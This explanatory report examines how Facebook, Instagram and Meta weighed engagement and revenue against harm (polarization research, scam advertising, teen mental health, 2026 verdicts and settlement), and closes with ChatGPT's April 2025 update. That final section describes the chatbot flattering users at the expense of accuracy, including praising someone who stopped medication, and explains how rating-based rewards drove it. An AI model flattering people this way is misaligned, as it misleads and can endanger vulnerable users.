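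Google's YouTube also depends on advertising, but it made a different choice in January 2019. It announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting fake cures for serious illnesses. People could still find these videos by searching. In December 2019 YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to.

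The 70% is YouTube's own figure, and the company did not publish the cost to its business. That cost was probably modest, because YouTube said the change affected less than 1% of its videos, whereas Stepanov's proposal would have changed ranking across Facebook. YouTube was also slow to act after years of pursuing a target of a billion hours of viewing a day. Even so, it decided which videos to stop promoting and accepted that people would watch less of them, while Facebook's team had to find a version of its fix that did not reduce visits.

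### A limit on lost revenue

In November 2025 Reuters reported on a much more explicit revenue guardrail at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Its articles, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, rely on internal documents about scam advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Late in 2024 Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud a day, and that these advertisements earned it about $7 billion a year.

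Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other suspected fraudsters more, which made their advertisements less competitive but also earned Meta more from each one it sold. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Another document put Meta's income from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. If the limit was firm, the team could have eliminated less than 4% of that income, even if it never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake.

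Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, though the manager who oversaw the vetting team had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Some of the documents partly support him, showing that managers planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027.

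Meta's experience in China is stronger evidence that its own decisions affected the amount of fraud. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Managers asked the team to pause after what a document called "follow-up from Zuck", and Meta disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

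The harm from scams is also easier to measure than anger in a feed, because victims lose money. A British regulator linked Meta's products to 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023. Some of the scammers would have found victims elsewhere if Meta had blocked them, but Meta's staff concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on its platforms than on Google.

### Did the feed make people more hostile?

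The charge that News Feed made politics angrier is harder to prove. It requires evidence that the ranking shows people more hostile material and that seeing this material changes them. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues audited Twitter, now called X, by comparing the posts its algorithm picked for roughly 800 users with the posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but not its choices of political posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, a 2025 paper, reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that reward engagement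 increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content.

To test the second claim, researchers have changed people's feeds and then measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They usually ask for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The main experiments since 2020 found small effects or none:

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Users | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
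|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | About a third less content from like-minded sources | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved down | About 1,250 | 10 days | About 2 degrees less |
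| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five rankings meant to reduce division or inform people | 9,386 | 6 months | About 1.5 degrees less |

Academic researchers ran the three 2020 experiments with Meta and published the results in July 2023. Meta paid the research costs, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project. People whose feeds showed the newest posts first spent less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed is therefore a poor stand-in for a less harmful one. A commentary in Tech Policy Press noted that Facebook's researchers had never treated the chronological feed as a reasonable alternative.

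In a leaked test from February 2018, a Facebook researcher switched off almost all of the News Feed's ranking for some users. Their experience got worse while the company earned more money, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021).

In *Science* in 2024, Bagchi and colleagues criticised the chronological-feed study because Facebook's emergency measures were active for part of it. The experiment ran from late September to late December 2020, and Facebook began to favour reputable news publishers a few days after the November election. For much of the trial, researchers were comparing the chronological feed with a version of the normal feed that favoured reputable news more than usual. The comparison is still fair for those months because users were assigned to feeds at random, but it may understate the effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking, which the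 company later restored.

Experiments in which people stop using Facebook altogether avoid this problem, but they cannot isolate the effect of the ranking. Allcott (2019) reports that people who deactivated their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became happier and less polarized, but knew less about the news. A six-week version in 2020 found effects on polarization close to zero.

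More recent studies have used browser extensions to reorder feeds without a company's help. The largest, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five rankings that promoted material such as constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, and reliable news. Together the rankings narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. That gap had been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year for decades. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not improve. A less divisive feed may therefore reduce engagement very little, although a Facebook manager who refused any measurable loss would still have rejected it.

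An algorithm can also change opinions without making people more hostile. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that users who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had begun to follow. The 2020 studies could have missed such an effect, since their participants had already used Facebook's algorithm for years. But X's algorithm promoted conservative content, so ranking by engagement may not have the same effect elsewhere.

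None of these experiments tests what the Polish and Spanish parties described. If a party writes angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, users with a chronological feed will see those posts too. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people does not change the party's incentives. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Facebook argued that American divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true, but it may still have made them worse.

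### What constrained the company

From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 the company proposed ending these votes. About 668,000 people voted on the proposal in December and 88% opposed it, but the threshold was around 300 million, so Facebook went ahead.

The Oversight Board, which Facebook created and funded through a trust, began taking cases in 2020. It can overrule the company on whether a particular post stays up, but its advice on wider policy is not binding, and it does not control how News Feed ranks posts. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked how News Feed had affected the visibility of his posts, and Facebook declined to answer.

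Advertisers had more direct power over revenue. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott over hate speech in July 2020, but Facebook had millions of advertisers, most of them small businesses that relied on it to find customers. Its revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier.

Shareholders can't remove Zuckerberg, because his special shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes with about an eighth of the stock. Critics often rightly call this a lack of accountability, but it also weakens the excuse that investors force a company to put growth first. When Facebook warned of slower growth in July 2018, its shares fell 19% in a day and Zuckerberg kept his job. He had more freedom than almost any other chief executive to accept fewer visits in exchange for a better feed.

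American regulators concentrated on privacy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case with Facebook in 2012 under an order that forbade the company to mislead users about their data. The FTC later accused Facebook of breaking that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, less than a month's revenue. A new order created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. Neither order stopped Facebook from ranking posts by the anger they caused, and American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

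Much of the evidence about the ranking became public because of Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving Facebook in 2021. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress, and they included research on teenagers that states later used in lawsuits. Congress did not regulate ranking in response, but the documents let outsiders compare Facebook's public explanations with its private ones, which users, advertisers and the Oversight Board had been unable to do.

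The Reuters documents have had a more direct legal effect. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam advertisements in December 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Santa Clara County, California, later sued the company to recover money people had lost, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta replied that the county was relying on a Reuters report that "distorts our motives".

These cases matter because Meta had already compared the cost of fines with its income from fraud. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, the income from its riskiest scam advertisements would almost certainly exceed any settlement. A fine that a company can pay from the proceeds does little to make it bear the costs it imposes on others.

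The European Union's Digital Services Act could change that calculation. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, well above the $7 billion a year that it estimated earning from high-risk scam advertisements. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from such advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

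The Act also applies to ranking. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found the design of Facebook and Instagram addictive and said that Meta should make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Both findings came more than two years after the Commission opened its investigations in 2024, and Meta can still contest them. The Commission's fines in earlier cases were also far below the maximum. It fined X €120 million and the shopping site Temu €200 million, according to PPC Land, and the largest fine as of July 2026 was €550 million, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). By Meta's 2024 estimate, high-risk scam advertisements would bring in that much in little more than a month.

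## Instagram and teenagers: internal research, verdicts and the 2026 settlement

In August 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to limit how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. The states that sued had accused Meta of making both apps addictive to children and hiding what it knew about the risks. Much of their evidence came from Meta's own staff, whose research on the subject went back to 2019.

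Meta had strong reasons to want teenagers, because they may stay for decades and can easily choose TikTok or Snapchat if they don't like Instagram. In one internal document, an employee wrote that to "win big with teens" Meta had to "bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Lawyers showed both documents to a Los Angeles jury in 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

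### What Meta's researchers found

Frances Haugen made some of the early research public in 2021. In one set of internal slides, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that it had asked this question only of girls who already had such worries, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The survey recorded what girls believed about the app, and a teenager can't easily know how she would have felt without it.

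An experiment can answer that question better, and Meta tried one in 2020 under the code name Project Mercury. Its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of giving up Meta's apps. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

In a November 2025 court filing, school districts suing Meta alleged that the company called off further work on the project and that staff internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reports that, according to the filing, one researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another allegedly worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The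 districts also alleged that Meta told Congress it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta replies that it stopped because the method was flawed, as the pilot had failed to overcome expectation effects. Participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. Drug trials deal with this by giving some patients a placebo, but a study of leaving a social network has no equivalent.

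The objection is sound and applies to nearly every study of this kind, but it is a better reason to improve the study than to abandon it. Researchers could have asked people beforehand what they expected, or measured something less open to suggestion, such as sleep. Project Mercury is also weaker evidence about teenagers than the publicity suggested, because the reported result concerns Facebook users in general, not teenagers on Instagram. It matters more as evidence of how Meta treated an unwelcome result, but the public has mostly seen that evidence through quotations chosen by Meta's opponents. Meta moved to strike the underlying documents. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

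Meta did take part in some such research. Later in 2020 it worked with academics on the six-week deactivation experiment that found almost no effect on polarization. The experiment also measured users' emotions, and the academics published those results in 2025.

### Safety measures that Meta allegedly refused

In the most widely reported allegation in the same filing, the school districts say that Meta removed an account only after catching it 17 times trying to traffic people for sex. They rely partly on sworn testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former head of safety and well-being at Instagram, who called the threshold very high by industry standards. Stone said that Meta's current policy is to remove such accounts as soon as someone flags them, which leaves open what the rule was when Jayakumar worked there.

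The school districts allege that Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that Instagram make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not see or easily contact them. According to the districts, the growth team then estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made the change. Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16 in 2021, and went further in 2024 when it introduced Teen Accounts. If the allegation is right, Meta knew of a simple protection against predators and delayed it for about two years to avoid losing users. Stone called the filing's claims "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

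Massachusetts similarly alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Mark Zuckerberg had overruled staff who wanted to ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to the state, he said that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Staff could hardly have had good data on a harm that might take years to appear, so the lack of data would have justified keeping almost any feature.

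Teenagers had told Instagram that seeing the number of "likes" on posts made them anxious, but when the company tested hiding the counts, its measures of well-being did not change. Instagram made hiding them optional in 2021. According to an internal slide, parents and the press would take this as a sign that the company cared. Meta's motive may have been partly public relations, but the company had little evidence that a stricter rule would help anyone.

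Several Meta insiders have since testified. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a federal jury in August 2026 that Meta consistently put profits over safety when it designed its products (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). He had warned Zuckerberg and other executives by email in 2021. He also testified that internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly acknowledged. At the same trial, the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of promoting the "Take a Break" feature although very few teenagers used it (Michigan Public, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Mosseri defended the company's record.

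Zuckerberg gave the standard commercial defence when he testified in Los Angeles, asking why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. That reasoning doesn't apply to compulsive users, who will come back however they feel.

### The disputed science

Researchers agree that depression and anxiety among American teenagers rose in the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread, but disagree about how much of the rise social media caused. Teenagers who use it heavily tend to report worse mental health, but unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more. The correlation is also small. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Critics objected that the analysis combined social media with television and other screen use, and boys with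 girls.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, which created a natural experiment. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students whose colleges already had the site with students whose colleges were still waiting. Mental health worsened when Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as it typically does when people lose a job. Expectations of harm could not have biased the result, since nobody in 2004 had read that Facebook was harmful. But the study covers only college students, and the site they used had no endless feed or videos.

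The 2020 deactivation experiment, with about 35,000 adults, is the largest direct test. Participants who gave up Facebook for the six weeks before the presidential election improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Those who gave up Instagram improved by 0.04, and the women aged 18 to 24 among them, the group closest to teenage girls, improved by 0.11. Participants knew which group they were in, so expectations may account for part of the effect.

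An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile, which few people would notice. Even so, a small average change can matter for people already close to a crisis. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and anyone more than two standard deviations above the average needs treatment. That is about 22,750 people in every million. If an app raises everyone's distress by 0.06 standard deviations, the number rises to about 26,200, an increase of 15%. The increase could be much larger if the app mainly harms vulnerable people, or close to zero if it mainly makes contented people a little less contented.

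Reviews of the experiments also differ. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames phones for the decline in teenagers' mental health, and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed very short studies with longer ones. People may feel worse after a day without social media because they miss it, but those who cut back for several weeks tended to feel better. Burnell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 randomised trials of cutting back on social media and found a small improvement in well-being. In one trial, by Davis and Goldfield, distressed young people aged 17 to 25 limited themselves to an hour of social media a day for three weeks and became less anxious and depressed.

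A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. It also thought some features could harm some young people. Meta goes further and says that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

There is much less evidence about people under 18, because most of the experiments recruited adults. An experiment in which individuals give up an app also cannot show what would happen if all their friends gave it up too. A girl who quits Instagram while her friends stay on it may miss out, so these experiments could underestimate the benefit of a limit that applies to everyone. The best reading of the research is that social media has a small average effect and probably a larger one on some teenagers, whom nobody can yet identify reliably.

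### How the lawsuits avoided Section 230

People who wanted to sue faced two obstacles. The science was uncertain, and under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, American internet companies are not legally responsible for what their users post. A girl who developed an eating disorder after seeing posts that glamorised starvation could sue the people who wrote them, but generally not the company that showed them to her.

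The lawyers who sued Meta therefore based their claims on the design of its apps, including endless feeds, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and filters that alter a user's face. Meta created these features and could remove any of them without deleting posts. A federal appeals court had accepted this reasoning in a simpler case in 2021, when it allowed parents to sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour.

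This argument is harder to apply to Instagram. Few people would scroll compulsively through dull posts, so a defendant can argue that any harm still comes from what users posted. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Meta and Google repeatedly objected in Los Angeles that questions were straying into content. The argument is hardest to apply to recommendations, because the algorithm is a design feature that works only by selecting content.

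The highest court in Massachusetts sided with the state in April 2026. It held that Section 230 does not automatically protect a company from claims about how it designs and runs its own product, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). The ruling binds only courts in that state. The US Supreme Court has not decided the question. It also matters to companies, including Meta, that make chatbots, which give answers that no other user wrote.

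### The verdicts of 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta on consecutive days in March, and a judge added to one of the awards in August:

| Date | Who decided | Finding | Award | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico jury | Meta misled consumers about the safety of its platforms | $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| 25 March | Los Angeles jury | Negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to one woman | $6 million, 70% of it from Meta | Meta filed notice on 7 July; Google said YouTube would appeal |
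| 6 August | New Mexico judge | The design of Facebook and Instagram created a public nuisance | $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |

The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she became depressed and developed body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with imagined flaws in her appearance. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial. Meta and Google pointed to medical records that described abuse at home, and to her therapist, who had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. In June the trial judge rejected requests from Meta and Google to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial.

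The jurors had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems. Their verdict is therefore compatible with abuse at home having done more damage, and with the small average effects in the experiments. Suppose Instagram harms five teenagers in a hundred badly, helps some others slightly and has no effect on the rest. A study of the average might find nothing, yet a jury that heard from one of those five would be right to say the app had harmed her. A verdict like this is not evidence of how many such teenagers there are.

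The New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The total depends on how often Meta misled people, not on how much anyone was injured.

Of the three decisions, the New Mexico judge's comes closest to a ruling on the general scientific question. The judge found that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling had contributed to increases in depression, anxiety, self-harm, eating disorders and suicide risk among the state's young people, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Most of the $567 million is for treatment. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reported that the court also ordered Meta to change how its platforms work. A judge must decide on the evidence the two sides present, while the National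 Academies committee could say that the evidence was insufficient. The ruling gives researchers no new data, though it settles what Meta owes New Mexico unless a higher court reverses it.

### The settlement with 47 states

By then, a much larger case was close to trial. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta together in federal court in 2023, and others had sued in their own courts. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the federal claims. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, she left it to a jury to decide whether Meta had deceived the public and designed its platforms in harmful ways. She also ruled that, if the federal law on children's data applied, Meta had not met that law's requirements for parental notice and consent.

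The trial of the first four states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August. Meta had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely, if not impossible. The two sides announced a settlement on 26 August, before Zuckerberg had testified.

Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day, after pressing the lawyers on its details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. It took effect immediately as a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge enters as a court order so that a breach can be punished. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, and New Mexico and Florida stayed out. Florida's attorney general called the settlement a "weak payoff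 attempt", according to Eastman's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (2026).

The main limits apply by default to users under 18, and only a parent can lift them. They become stricter if Meta's rivals adopt the same rules:

| | Under the settlement now | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | 1 hour on each app |
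| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these two limits | 5 years | 10 years |
| Payments to the 47 states and other parties | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

The stricter daily limit would give a teenager who uses only Instagram one hour instead of two, but a teenager who splits the time equally between Instagram and Facebook would still have two hours.

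Meta must also silence most notifications during school hours and overnight, hide like counts and block cosmetic-surgery filters. Teenagers will see prompts to stop after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes of total daily use. They can choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised, or their parents can choose it for them. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block.

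An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years, with access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and will report to a committee of state attorneys general. The public will see only summaries. The auditor has no right to legally privileged documents. This exception is sensitive because the judge had raised concerns at the hearing about Meta's handling of privilege. Meta also agreed to share data from consenting users with a new research foundation (Meta, 2026). That could help with the shortage of evidence about teenagers, although users who consent may differ from those who don't.

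### The money and the limits

The payments are small for a company of Meta's size. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow". Spread over ten years, the maximum of $17.1 billion comes to about $1.7 billion a year, or 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and the guaranteed minimum comes to 0.6%. The maximum yearly payment is less than 3% of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), and about a quarter of the $7 billion a year that Meta once estimated it earned from high-risk scam advertisements.

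The payments are also fixed, so Meta owes the same amount next year whether teenagers spend more or less time on Instagram. The payments therefore give its product teams no reason to change anything. They can discourage future misconduct only by making the threat of another lawsuit credible.

The design limits work differently because they restrict what the product teams can do. A teenager who now spends three hours a day on Instagram will lose one of those hours unless a parent intervenes, and Meta cannot restore it even if an A/B test shows that longer sessions raise revenue. The night block and the time limit are also much stronger than "Take a Break", since teenagers cannot ignore them.

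The limits may still cost Meta little. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported spending an average of about 54 minutes a day on Instagram, well below the daily limit, so it will mostly affect heavy users. Raffoul and colleagues (2023) estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion from Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2022. At that level, the limits would have to cut Meta's income from teenagers by about 30% to cost as much as the guaranteed payments. Heavy users are probably the right people to target, though, and whether the limits protect them matters more than how much they cost Meta.

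The limits therefore constrain Meta's conduct more than the money does, if they work. Children can give a false age, and parents can lift the limits to avoid arguments. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta has six months from 26 August to make most of the product changes and up to a year to add the stronger age checks. Whether teenagers sleep more or feel better won't be known for some time.

The states would probably not have won these limits without the threat of much larger penalties. Engstrom thought some of the limits would have been hard to obtain through legislation, and courts have blocked several state laws on children's use of social media on free-speech grounds. A New Mexico judge's ruling in October, in a separate case about privacy and other matters, showed that the threat was real. The jury had found 43.9 million violations, which at $5,000 each came to $219 billion. The judge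 reduced this to $25 billion, which is still more than Meta will pay all 47 states and grows by 15% a year, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*.

More lawsuits will follow, because the settlement does not cover claims by individuals or school districts. About 2,000 cases were linked to Kaley's. If Meta paid the same $4.2 million in each, the total would be $8.4 billion, though many cases will fail and the damages will vary. Meta earns $4.2 million in about eleven minutes, so a single verdict matters to it mainly as an indication of how the other cases might end.

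Litigation has been slow. Meta agreed to hide like counts by default, about five years after it made this an option, and to ban the cosmetic-surgery filters, about six years after Zuckerberg allegedly kept them. A child who joined Instagram at 13 in 2023, when the states sued, will be an adult before the first five years of the settlement end.

It has also left Meta's competitors free to carry on as before. Teenagers in the Gallup survey spent more time on TikTok and YouTube than on Instagram, and Meta says that those who reach a limit on one app simply move to another. That argument serves Meta's interests, but it is probably true of some teenagers. The settlement tries to address this by giving the states about 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments (Fortune, 2026). The states therefore have a financial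 reason to pursue Meta's rivals. TikTok and YouTube have little commercial reason to agree voluntarily, since they would have to pay and would also lose some of teenagers' time, but Massachusetts is already suing TikTok over similar claims.

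## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot was flattering people excessively. OpenAI described its mistake within a week, whereas outsiders learned how Meta weighed growth against safety only after a whistleblower copied its documents and states sued it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that some of the company's testers had sensed a problem before the release.

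Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Some of ChatGPT's replies were silly, as when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and it replied that the idea had potential. Others were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

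### How user ratings changed the model

OpenAI first trains a chat model on a large body of text, then on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts and OpenAI scores the answers with a set of reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well.

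The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also like to hear that they are right. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic, a rival AI company, examined models that predict which answers people will prefer. These models often rated a well-written answer that confirmed a user's misconception above an accurate one.

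OpenAI believes that the new signal from user ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. If the ratings carry 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 6.8 to 6.2. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI has not published the real weights, but a small change in them could have been enough to make the model sycophantic.

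The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The company found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### The decision to release

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest outside account of the update. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to the article, engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Results from OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour were generally good too, but none of its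 release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

OpenAI then ran A/B tests of the remaining versions on a small share of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day, according to four employees.

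HH also had to pass a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers had found the model slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal test. Even so, OpenAI's version makes the warning sound vaguer than it apparently was.

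HH's numbers were good, but OpenAI's testers were uneasy about it. The company released it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called "the wrong call". Users began complaining at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

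That version, called GG, was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

### Growth pressure and the missing test

OpenAI began measuring ChatGPT's growth closely in early 2023, when Nick Turley, a product manager who later ran ChatGPT, hired a firm to track its hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users. Turley recalled that this was controversial among researchers, who asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI also needed billions of dollars from investors to pay for staff and computers, and by that autumn it had to justify a valuation of $500 billion.

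OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Microsoft's researchers had recommended a similar measure for Bing, but the April 2025 update exposed a weakness in it, since people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

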